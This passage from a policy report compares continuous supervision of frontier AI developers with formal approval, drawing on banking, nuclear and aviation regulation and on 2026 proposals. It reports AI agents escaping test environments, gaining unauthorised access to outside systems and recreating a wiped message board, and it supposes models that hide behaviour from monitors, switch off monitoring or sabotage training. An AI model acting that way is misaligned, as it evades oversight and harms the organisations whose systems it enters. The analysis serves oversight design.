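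The formula leaves out several things that could make the chances worse. Some harms may give no warning. If one in five gave none, the 70 percent in the table would fall to 56. There may also be more than one dangerous event, and with a 70 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping three separate events is about 35 percent. Finally, a thief or a deceptive model can choose when to act. A model that understood its monitors might behave well until it no longer mattered whether anyone noticed.

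The formula also omits factors that could improve the chances. Some harms cannot happen immediately, because growing a pathogen or moving a large set of stolen weights takes time. If a danger always took exactly 60 days, a 59-day response would work every time. The formula also leaves out problems that supervisors prevent before there is any warning, for instance by getting a company to improve its security before a thief tries to break in.

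### Which harms leave time to act

Nobody has measured the average warning times for AI harms, but the way each harm happens gives some idea of when supervisors could act.

| Harm | Possible warning | What can still be reversed | When supervision helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow misuse of a hosted model, such as fraud | Weeks or months, with repeated cases | The developer can restrict the model, although earlier victims may not recover their losses | After the first cases |
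| Theft of weights | Perhaps hours or days of suspicious activity | Nothing, once a thief has a usable copy | Before anyone breaks in |
| Publication of weights | The developer's own release plans | Nothing, once others have copies | Before publication |
| Release of a pathogen made with AI help | Suspicious requests during months of preparation | Health authorities can limit the outbreak but cannot recall the pathogen | While the person is still preparing |
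| Loss of control during internal use | Weeks of odd behaviour, or none if the model hides it | The company can stop agents on its own systems, but perhaps not copies elsewhere | Before an agent gets out |

Supervision works well when misuse of a hosted model, such as fraud, grows gradually. The first cases do harm, but they give the developer and the supervisor a reason to look for others. Even a response that takes several weeks can then prevent most of the harm.

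Theft of model weights gives a supervisor much less time. A supervisor who reads about an intrusion the next morning may be too late to stop the weights from being taken. Supervision is more useful beforehand, when the supervisor can check who can copy the weights and how quickly the company would notice a large transfer. By contrast, the company chooses when to publish weights, so a supervisor with the legal power to delay publication has enough warning to act. That warning does not help a supervisor who can only respond after harm occurs. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

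Once someone releases a pathogen, a supervisor at an AI company can do almost nothing. Before then, the supervisor might help by making sure the developer refuses dangerous requests and reports suspicious customers. Neither measure helps if the person uses an open-weight model.

Loss of control is harder to classify. Agents may leave many signs while still on the company's systems, as OpenAI's did, but stopping them once may not be enough. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, and the agents made a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. A supervisor would have to check that a correction had worked under the same conditions before letting the company continue.

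### Harm that comes before release

Supporters of supervision have a good reply to part of this objection. A pre-release review also comes too late to prevent harm during internal deployment. If a model began sabotaging its successor's training, only someone already watching the company could step in.

The reply succeeds against a review timed to public release, which would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in. But a government could require approval earlier. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers need permission before training any model above a large computing threshold. The regulator would check the planned model, the expected growth in the model's abilities, the timetable and the security measures. It would monitor training and agree with the developer on experiments to run on the finished model. How the developer could use the model would depend on the results.

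Approval before training has its own limits, because the model does not exist yet. Officials can judge a computer system's security from its plans and past tests, but they can only estimate what a new model will be able to do. They would have to keep checking during training and be able to stop it if the estimate proved wrong. *Certified Safe* also names unauthorised internal use as one of the main enforcement problems. A company could start using a model before approval, and the regulator would need a way to find out. An approval system that covers internal use therefore needs something close to continuous supervision.

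Outsiders can also help stop an incident. Hugging Face could not switch off OpenAI's agents, but it publicly reported the break-in three days before OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and its report could have alerted someone able to switch them off. Insiders have the advantage only if they understand what they see and have the authority to stop it. An automatic limit on what agents can reach may do more in the first few minutes than either insiders or outsiders.

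### Near misses as evidence

Supervisors can learn about a disaster that has never happened by studying its precursors, the smaller events that warn of a larger one. Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used precursors to estimate how close reactors have come to serious accidents.

Its analysts start with a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures leading to core damage. They enter the equipment that failed and calculate the chance that the other failures needed for core damage would also have happened. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators does not start. If the other generator fails 1 time in 20, and staff fail to restore power in time in 1 of 10 such cases, the chance of core damage is 1 in 200.

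The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 for the faults at Davis-Besse. Regulators can use such figures to rank events that did no harm and learn which safeguards are weak without waiting for a meltdown.

AI supervisors could begin in the same way, by recording which protections failed in an incident and which held. In the Hugging Face case, the restrictions on internet access failed and the company missed early warnings, but OpenAI could still stop the agents. Quantifying the remaining danger would be much harder. Nuclear analysts have decades of records on pumps and generators, but nobody has comparable records of how often a developer fails to regain control of a capable model.

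Multiplying the protections' failure rates could also be misleading. Suppose three protections each fail 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. If the same skill lets an agent defeat all of them, the chance may be close to 1 in 10. A capable agent, unlike a pump, might study the other safety equipment. Supervisors should therefore test protections both separately and together against an agent that is trying to get past them.

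Near misses are also useful because one company's incident can prompt a search at another. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Apparently, no one had recognised these incidents until someone knew what to search for. Four incidents amount to about 1 in 35,000 records, if each incident is counted as one record.

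### Why a clean record proves little

Companies may point to years without a catastrophe as evidence that their controls work. Statisticians can measure how much such a record shows with the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its probability in each trial is about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. This is because an event with probability *p* in each trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never occurring, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

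If five developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe, they provide 50 company-years of evidence. The upper limit on the risk of catastrophe is then still about 6 percent per company each year. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take the same five companies 6,000 years without a catastrophe. However long the clean record is, a risk at the upper limit would lead to three catastrophes on average over the next period of the same length.

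The rule gives a similarly weak result for Anthropic's evaluations. None of the 141,000 records ended in catastrophe, so the upper limit on the rate of catastrophe is about 1 in 47,000, which is not much lower than the observed rate of break-ins. These records alone therefore cannot show that a catastrophe is much less likely than a break-in, although there are other good reasons to think so.

Even this limit assumes that the trials are alike and that someone would notice every event. If a company's monitoring catches only half of the attempts at sabotage, finding none raises the limit to 6/*n*. A new model also starts a partly new record, because its predecessor's good behaviour may not carry over. Past experience is even less informative about human extinction, because anyone alive to check the record would find no extinction in it, however high the risk had been.

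### Economic models of approval and gradual adoption

The economists Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study how much a regulator should learn about a product before it is in use and how much afterwards. In their model, the product is either good or bad for society. Tests cost money and change the regulator's estimate of the chance that it is good. The regulator approves the product if the estimate rises far enough and abandons it if the estimate falls too low. After approval, evidence from use keeps changing the estimate, and the regulator withdraws the product if the estimate falls far enough.

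The threshold for withdrawing a product lies between the thresholds for approving it and for giving up on testing it. In a hypothetical case, a regulator might approve a product if the estimated chance that it is good is above 80 percent, withdraw it below 40 and stop testing it below 20. At 30 percent, the regulator should keep testing an unapproved product but withdraw one already on sale, because more testing costs only money, while continuing to sell a product that is probably bad does harm.

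The model also covers liability, which makes a company pay for damage. Liability can replace approval if the company receives all the benefits of a good product, because paying for all the damage then gives it the same incentives as society. If others receive much of the benefit, full liability discourages useful experiments. Henry and colleagues recommend combining liability with approval and withdrawal when the benefits to others are small. When those benefits are large, they recommend dropping liability and applying more lenient standards for approval and withdrawal.

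These recommendations assume that withdrawal ends the harm. That is reasonable for many uses of a hosted model but false for published weights. If withdrawal does nothing, preventing harm depends entirely on the decision to approve, so the regulator should generally want stronger evidence first. Liability also becomes less useful, because a company cannot pay for damage far beyond its own value. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) considers intermediate cases, where officials learn more only after an activity begins and undoing it is possible but costly. It finds that regulators should sometimes commit not to reopen their decision.

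A government can also limit irreversible harm by slowing the spread of a technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can adopt a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. If there is a disaster, some of the sectors that adopted the technology cannot return to the old one. Gradual adoption leaves fewer sectors stuck, and each year without a disaster makes everyone a little more confident that the technology is safe.

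In the model's main example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance is still about 8 percent. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when something goes wrong.

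In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time can do better than leaving companies to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting the results, and their example is not a forecast for AI. It assumes that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, and that the economy continues after a disaster. Slower adoption would be less attractive if people could learn only from wide use, while the case for caution would be stronger than the model suggests if the economy did not survive a disaster.

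The expected loss in the model is proportional to the chance that a sector cannot switch back. If supervisors halved that chance, they would halve the expected loss, and society could adopt the technology sooner. For AI, supervisors would need to check that a hospital can still treat patients with its AI systems switched off, and that an electricity company still employs people who can run the grid without AI.

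## What is lost when supervision replaces a formal approval

If supervisors can watch a company all year and stop it when necessary, a government might decide that it does not need to approve each model as well. Developers would then release models faster because they would not have to wait for approval. But an approval system does several things that supervisors cannot easily do.

### Who has to prove what

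*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works this way with new medicines. It usually wants stronger evidence than a company would collect for itself, so companies test more. They also try to keep the agency's trust, since they will need its approval for their next drug.

With supervision alone, the burden is on the supervisor to justify stopping a release. Suppose a developer tests a new model in 100 trials, and in one of them the model tries to switch off the software monitoring it. The developer suspects a fault in the test. Everyone agrees that the model would be too dangerous if it did this in more than 1 percent of such tasks. One attempt in 100 trials gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.4 percent, so the developer cannot show that the model is safe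 enough, and the supervisor cannot show that it is too dangerous.

| | Approval | Supervision alone |
|---|---|---|
| While nobody knows the answer | The model stays unreleased | The developer may release it |
| Who needs more tests | The developer, which is losing sales | The supervisor, who must find staff and computing power |
| What would settle the matter | About 455 more trials without another attempt | Enough further attempts to show a rate above 1 percent |
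| The likelier mistake | Customers wait for a safe model | Customers use a dangerous one |

Under supervision alone, a developer may prefer to leave open the question of whether its model is safe. The drug industry gives some reason to expect this, because the FDA often asks for further studies after approval, when the company is already selling the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. Some of the studies may have needed more time, but with approval already granted, the companies had also lost their main reason to hurry.

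The law can make it easier or harder for a supervisor to object. Some US courts have used a 1966 definition under which an imprudent banking practice is unsafe if its "possible consequences" include abnormal risk or loss. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule in 2025, and the final version (Federal Register, 2026) has been in force since November 2. It generally requires that material financial harm be likely. One attempt in 100 trials would probably meet a "possible" standard but not a "likely" one.

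A legislature could therefore choose a low standard for AI and let supervisors hold a release while the developer answers their questions. US banking law already allows temporary orders before a case is finished if waiting would probably cause serious losses. Such a rule for AI would remove much of the disadvantage, though someone would still have to notice the problem before the release.

Approval also has a weakness, because it depends on good tests. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and how to measure it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI has comparable tests, or even a clear definition of a new product, since developers and customers can modify a model after its approval. An official might therefore approve a model based on tests that prove very little. However, a supervisor would rely on the same poor tests, and under supervision the uncertainty would favour release.

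### Decisions that outsiders cannot read

An approval usually leaves a public record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission invited comments on NuScale's reactor design before certifying it in a published rule, and the FDA publishes its reviews of many new drugs. Opponents can ask a court whether the agency's reasons support its decision, but the court will only consider this if it accepts that the decision harms them. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the challengers had not shown such harm.

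Bank supervision gives outsiders much less to read. US freedom-of-information law exempts examination reports from disclosure. Under 12 CFR 261.20 (reprinted by CustomsMobile), confidential supervisory information belongs to the Federal Reserve Board. Even the bank generally needs written permission to disclose it, so a bank that thinks its examiner is being unreasonable cannot simply publish the examiner's letter.

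The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) gives the usual justification for keeping supervision confidential, that banks speak more candidly when the information stays private. That is plausible, and engineers at an AI company would probably be more candid too. But secrecy also protects supervisors who accept a weak explanation, as the OCC's examiners did at Wells Fargo.

Supervisory requests are also difficult to appeal. Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, points out that most supervisory communications are not legally binding, although banks usually follow them. He writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that supervision has few parallels elsewhere in administrative law. A company that gives in to an informal request may have no order to challenge in court, and the public may never learn of the request.

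US bank regulators have proposed loosening some confidentiality rules. In August 2026, the OCC proposed to let banks share more information without asking first and to release some older supervisory information. The FDIC's board approved a similar proposal on sharing in June, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). For AI, the policy group ARI proposes confidential filings, a public annual report that combines them, and prompt court review of emergency orders.

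Court review would give developers a real appeal. Releasing old documents would be less useful for AI than for banking, because the models they describe might have been off the market for years. Supervisors could instead publish a short explanation whenever they allow a release despite an unresolved finding, showing who decided and why without revealing trade secrets.

### Similar firms, different treatment

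Supervisors who use their own judgement will sometimes judge similar cases differently. The best measurement of this is *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), which uses ratings from 1996 to 2010 of banks that alternate between federal and state examiners. The examiners take turns every 12 or 18 months, so a bank's condition does not determine who examines it.

Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners made the rest. At banks where the Federal Reserve was the federal examiner, the federal share was 73 percent. The difference between federal and state examiners was largest in the grade for management, which depends most on judgement. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so on average a bank's rating worsened when federal examiners came and recovered somewhat when state examiners returned.

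This inconsistency may have been harmful. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones had higher rates of bank failure, and some banks seem to have adjusted their accounts shortly before the stricter examiners arrived.

The banks in the study were mostly small, and all had good ratings when they entered the rotation. The study also compares different agencies, and the state examiners had fewer resources. A single national AI agency would avoid such differences between agencies. But it could still have a separate team at each developer, and after a few years the team at OpenAI might accept something that the team at Anthropic would not. Horizontal examinations would help the agency notice these inconsistencies.

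Officials who approve products use judgement, like supervisors, but when they publish their reasons, the next applicant can see what evidence was enough and complain if it is treated more harshly. Wills accepts that companies under supervision may not always know how to comply.

Supervisors may not know exactly what they are aiming for. Tarullo notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so people can blame almost any bank failure on supervisors. An AI law that told supervisors only to keep developers "safe" would create the same problem.

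### More ways to steal secrets

A thief could bribe, threaten or hack anyone with deep access to an AI company. A supervisory agency adds another danger because it collects several competitors' secrets in one place.

Hackers used an administrator's account to get into the email of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank supervisor. They had access to about 103 mailboxes and 150,000 messages from May 2023 until early 2025, according to *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). Microsoft noticed the unusual activity and warned the agency. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) confirmed that the hackers had reached supervisory information that banks had provided.

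The break-in also made supervision harder. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). According to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*, the OCC said its on-site examiners still had the access they needed. This is a practical reason to examine the most sensitive material at the company and leave it there.

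AI testers have security problems too. LawAI (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, announced a serious failure to contain an AI agent in the summer of 2026.

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other fields that AI companies could copy. Most of them would also make a supervisor's work harder.

| Field | Safeguard | Possible cost to an AI supervisor |
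|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank inspections | Inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems | Cannot run new tests on those systems |
| International nuclear inspections | Inspectors go to agreed points, and national officials may accompany them | Less chance of finding something unexpected |
| US facilities for highly classified information | Visitors give up personal devices, and staff escort anyone without clearance | Employees may say less in front of an escort |
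| Patent lawsuits | Reviewers read source code on the owner's secured computers and remove no copies | Specialists elsewhere cannot check the evidence |

An AI agency could use the strictest safeguards for model weights and training methods, and lighter ones for safety reports and interviews.

An approval agency also needs access to company secrets to judge a model, so formal approval would not avoid the security problem. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing, which may send login details and sensitive data over the internet. Supervision adds risk mainly because supervisors may read almost anything and stay for years.

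### Staff for five developers, or for forty

The New York Fed had about 20 people supervising each of its largest banks in 2014, including specialists. At that rate, five frontier developers would need about 100 supervisors. This may be too few, because AI supervisors would have to do more of their own testing than bank supervisors do. The developers could pay for them through fees, as banks often do, but finding 100 people with the right skills would be harder.

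The table compares this with a review of each finished model, assuming each developer releases three models a year, ten people spend 21 working days on each review, and a person works 230 days a year.

| Number of developers | Full supervisory teams | Reviews of finished models only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 people | 14 people |
| 40 | 800 people | 110 people |

Reviews before release would need fewer people than continuous supervision, but the reviewers would see far less and would miss most internal use of the models. The difference in staffing still matters if dozens of companies reach capabilities that only a few have now. An agency that still had 100 supervisors could then assign only two or three to each of 40 developers. They could read reports and attend some meetings, but they would not know the company as well as a full team does.

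Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, suggests a tiered system if there are too many developers for each to have a full team, with full teams only for the most important companies. With 40 developers, the agency might keep five full teams and assign three people to each of the other 35, for a total of 205 staff. That is affordable, but a smaller developer's model could be as dangerous as a market leader's model from a year earlier. Silicon Valley Bank received lighter supervision while it was growing into a large bank, and its supervisors were slow to adjust.

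Carpenter and Ezell think formal approval, too, probably works best with a small number of firms, because the regulator has to know who is developing what. But approval can make developers do most of the testing, so the government's costs rise more slowly as the number of firms grows.

### Risks between companies and outside the scheme

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said bank supervisors had concentrated on individual banks and neglected how one bank's trouble could spread to others. Supervisory teams at separate AI companies could make the same mistake. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models that broke into other organisations' systems during security testing. Each company's supervisors might have treated their own case as one badly configured test, but someone who saw all three would suspect a weakness in how the industry tests its models.

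Other dangers might appear only when agents from different companies interact, though Bennett considers this very speculative. Approving models one at a time would not help much with these dangers, so replacing approval with supervision loses little here.

Governments lose more by replacing approval with supervision when the developer is abroad. A country can refuse to let a foreign company sell an unapproved model, just as it can keep out an unapproved medicine, but it cannot normally send its own supervisors into the company's offices. It could make supervision a condition of selling there, but the developer's home government might object, especially if the officials wanted to see model weights. A developer seeking approval could give officials less access, since it could send evidence or allow tests of the finished model.

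Neither continuous supervision nor formal approval would automatically find a developer that hides its work. As Carpenter and Ezell discuss, cloud companies could report very large training runs to the government. But these companies would be less likely to notice someone making an existing model more dangerous with a small amount of further training.

### Officials with too much to do, or too much power

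People with other complaints about AI will want to use any agency that can see inside the companies. Politicians might ask supervisors hired to prevent catastrophes to also check for discrimination, privacy violations or unfair prices. These are legitimate concerns, but each would take time from the original job and give officials another reason to intervene. Wills would limit the agency's mandate to the most serious risks. Bennett would send other complaints to other regulators, but admits this is "easier said than done".

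Political misuse is more worrying. An official who can delay a company's next model can get a favour without issuing an order. The official could mention in a private meeting that a chatbot seems unfair to the government, and the company might change its answers without anyone outside knowing why. Banking regulators already take a similar danger seriously. The Federal Reserve's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026) proposes to stop the agency from using supervision to push banks into "politicized or unlawful discrimination".

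Officials can misuse approvals too, by holding up a model until its developer cooperates. But a long delay is at least visible, and the developer can point to the published criteria. Under continuous supervision, officials have many more private conversations with developers in which to apply pressure. A law could require supervisors to record every request they make to change a model's behaviour, and could give an inspector general access to the records.

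A government can also weaken supervision by cutting staff, without changing the law. The Federal Reserve, for example, plans to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. If a government dismisses half its supervisors, companies have little reason to object because releases continue as before. The same cut at an approval agency creates a backlog of applications that companies complain about, although officials may respond by approving models too quickly.

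### Which losses better design could reduce

Security depends heavily on how the supervision is designed, because an agency can leave model weights at the company and store less in its own offices. Careful rules could also reduce secrecy and political misuse. Some confidentiality would remain, since employees would probably say less if every conversation became public.

Inconsistency is harder to remove. An agency can give its supervisors detailed instructions and check that they comply, but Tarullo warns that such controls may discourage the judgement that makes supervisors useful. He thinks AI may eventually help agencies monitor their own supervisors and find risks the supervisors miss. Until then, a government that wants officials to notice unfamiliar dangers will have to accept some inconsistent decisions.

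Some drawbacks of continuous supervision are inherent. A full team at every company is expensive, supervisors are difficult to place inside foreign developers, and the burden of proof shifts from the developer to the supervisors. A legislature can make it easy for supervisors to stop a release, but the model still goes out if they are busy, mistaken or afraid to act. This matters most when the harm would be irreversible.

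## Ways of combining approval with supervision

A government can require approval and also supervise, as governments do in older industries. A national bank in the US needs a charter before it opens, a reactor needs a licence before it runs, and an aircraft type needs a certificate before airlines can carry passengers in it. Examiners and inspectors then supervise firms that have already had to show they meet the requirements for approval. People who cite these industries in favour of supervising AI companies without any approval leave out that first step.

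### What the older approvals do

People who want to open a national bank apply to the OCC, which considers whether they have enough capital, competent managers and a realistic business plan. Turning away a dishonest founder at this stage does little harm because the bank has no depositors yet, whereas closing the same bank five years later might start a run. But the OCC is approving the company, and banks seldom need permission for a new kind of loan or account, so examiners are mostly responsible for noticing a dangerous one.

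A nuclear licence covers one plant at one site. It settles some matters that would be almost impossible to correct later, such as the plant's location and the strength of its containment building. The applicant must also explain in writing how the plant would behave in an accident, and inspectors can compare the plant with that document for decades. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the operator change the plant without prior approval only if the change meets several conditions. For example, the change must not increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally.

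Inspectors can also help to complete an approval. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but the owner could not load fuel into either reactor until the NRC found that the finished reactor met hundreds of criteria in its licence. Inspectors checked the work during construction, and the NRC allowed fuel to be loaded into the first one in August 2022. Supervisors inside an AI company could similarly follow a model through training, and their findings could inform the decision on whether to release it.

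An aircraft certificate is the closest precedent for approving an AI model, because a single approval of a design covers thousands of copies. Manufacturers also need approval for later design changes, so they deal with the certifying officials far more often than a bank deals with the people who granted its charter.

### Approving the company or the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach resembles bank supervision. It makes sense for matters such as security and internal use, which depend on a company's conduct and may become dangerous before any model is finished. But a law that covers companies can still require approval of their products. The FAA, for example, audits Boeing's quality system and also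 certifies its aircraft.

Wills's proposal, under which developers need the equivalent of a licence, also resembles a bank charter. His test requires supervision to be necessary, important enough to justify the discretion it gives officials, and able to achieve its purpose. Supervision of internal use meets the first condition fairly easily, because a review timed to public release comes too late. The second is more open to dispute because Wills calls many of the most serious risks speculative, though he wrote before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. On the third, the banking research supports supervision of ordinary risks, but nobody has comparable evidence for catastrophes.

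The test is more helpful if a legislature applies it to each supervisory power separately, rather than accepting or rejecting supervision as a whole. Officials may need discretion to decide which internal logs to read, because nobody can list the important ones in advance. They may need less discretion to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, if that could be decided through an approval with published criteria.

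*Certified Safe* proposes an approval system for AI modelled on the one for aircraft. A model that passed experiments agreed on during its training would get a "deployment card". The card would state how the developer may use the model and which safety measures must continue. The paper argues that approval suits AI because developers build their models in similar stages, few models are large enough to need checking, and applicants would have to reveal what they know.

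*Certified Safe* also cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of the 737 MAX, whose design the FAA had certified. The domestic record also owes a lot to maintenance, pilot training and airworthiness directives, so it is better evidence for approval with continuing oversight than for approval alone. The paper's recommendations reflect this, covering everything from early development to the period after deployment.

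The paper names several obstacles. A computing threshold may cover harmless models, and the process could slow American developers. More seriously, nobody has a complete list of requirements for a safe model or reliable experiments to test them. The FAA can require a wing to survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, but nobody can yet write a similar rule about loss of control.

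*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments first require developers to follow broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely watch how they do so, and write more specific rules as they learn. Supervisors would thereby gain the experience needed for a stricter approval process.

### Resident examiners with a separate test team

The most detailed combined design is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for certain dangers and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The regulator would set minimum standards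 for these frameworks and raise the standards over time.

ARI wants a standing team like the Federal Reserve's to examine each developer's practices, and separate federal teams to test its models. It wants both because they catch different failures. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners can discover that the company never ran a test.

A companion piece, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, describes a year at a fictional company called Unicorn AI. A resident team of 10 to 12 people reads the company's test results and its records of who raised concerns with whom. Unicorn must tell the government 45 days before it uses a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test the model without its safeguards to find out what it can do. The model undergoes another evaluation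 before public release.

In the story, the specialists get further with hacking tasks than Unicorn's own testers did, and the model is found to have crossed a threshold. The lead examiner sends a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy. In the meantime, Unicorn keeps the model out of use, which its own framework requires even without an emergency order.

If the specialists find nothing in 30 days, Unicorn can go ahead. If they find a problem and the two sides disagree about the remedy, the model stays on hold. This is a sensible compromise, because a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous behaviour would have to resolve the doubt before using the model. Its weak point is the deadline, since a short-staffed test team can run out of time and miss something. The team can ask for an extension if it gives a written reason.

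The resident teams would also be expensive. Unicorn is the twelfth company in the scheme, and twelve teams of 10 to 12 people would need 120 to 144 staff, not counting the people who test models. ARI's blueprint would let private verifiers share the work later. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer.

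### An industry body

Google proposed an industry-run regulator in June 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, under which the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

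According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Google's proposal would have developers submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of offering the model in the US. This pre-release review might grow into an approval, but it includes little supervision. Thomas would add supervision by having the body's staff audit training, internal models and what happens after release.

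The main attraction of a self-regulatory body is that it could pay enough to hire skilled staff. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to let a government agency offer. The main worry is that the industry would run its own regulator. FINRA addresses this by having 12 public members and 10 industry members on its board, and Thomas would also give independent members a majority. He would fund the body through a charge on computing providers so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

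Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a majority on the board is enough. They compare industry funding with the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 crisis, by the firms they rated. They also think that certifying one version of a model means little when models change so quickly, and would rather certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring. If the White House took that advice, its plan would become much more like supervision.

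### What Anthropic and OpenAI would accept

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it.

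The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these conditions could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Although a narrow power protects developers from officials who want political favours, "imminent" is the wrong test for a decision before release, because the harm may be a year away when the chance to prevent it is about to pass.

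OpenAI also published a framework in June that would build on the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises what appears to be the same plan. Under that plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. It also doubts the plan to create a market of private assessors, because there are about five frontier developers and the government might assess their models faster and more independently.

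Even when it works badly, ARI's design offers more than this. If a CAISI team finished on time and found something alarming, it would still have to hope that the developer listened, whether willingly or for fear of being sued.

### Permanent outsiders

Leicht would start supervision without a law. Staff from organisations such as METR would work permanently at each developer. They would read its messages and logs, talk to its executives, and have a direct line to someone in government, but they would have no power to stop anything. If they found a problem, the White House would decide what to do, and might simply phone the company.

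Leicht prefers outside evaluators to officials partly because they already have the skills and developers' safety staff trust them. They could also work for whichever agency ends up in charge of AI. He thinks permanent government staff inside private companies would be too intrusive. He admits the evaluators may grow too close to their hosts, but expects the danger to shrink once the government requires their presence instead of leaving companies to choose whether to invite them.

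This plan is the only one that could begin quickly, but it relies entirely on the administration in office, which may ignore a warning or use one as a pretext. Leicht regards it as a stopgap and would prefer legislation.

| Proposal | Who watches | When | Power to stop a model | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Resident federal examiners and separate federal testers, perhaps with private verifiers later | All year, with tests before internal use and before release | The model waits during a dispute over safeguards; emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them | Government for its own staff; developers for private verifiers, through a common fund |
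| FINRA-style body | An industry body under a federal agency | Up to 30 days before release (Google); throughout a model's life (Thomas) | None while voluntary; later a condition of US deployment | Industry (Google); computing providers (Thomas) |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | Periodically | Commerce Department, for imminent and very large risks | Developers may pay the evaluators |
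| OpenAI's apparent plan | CAISI and private assessors | Before release | None for CAISI | Undecided |
| Leicht | Outside evaluators | All year and after incidents | None of their own | Undecided, possibly government contracts |

### Congress in December 2026

Congress has enacted none of these designs, but three serious bills now exist. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

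The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining approval with supervision. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve.

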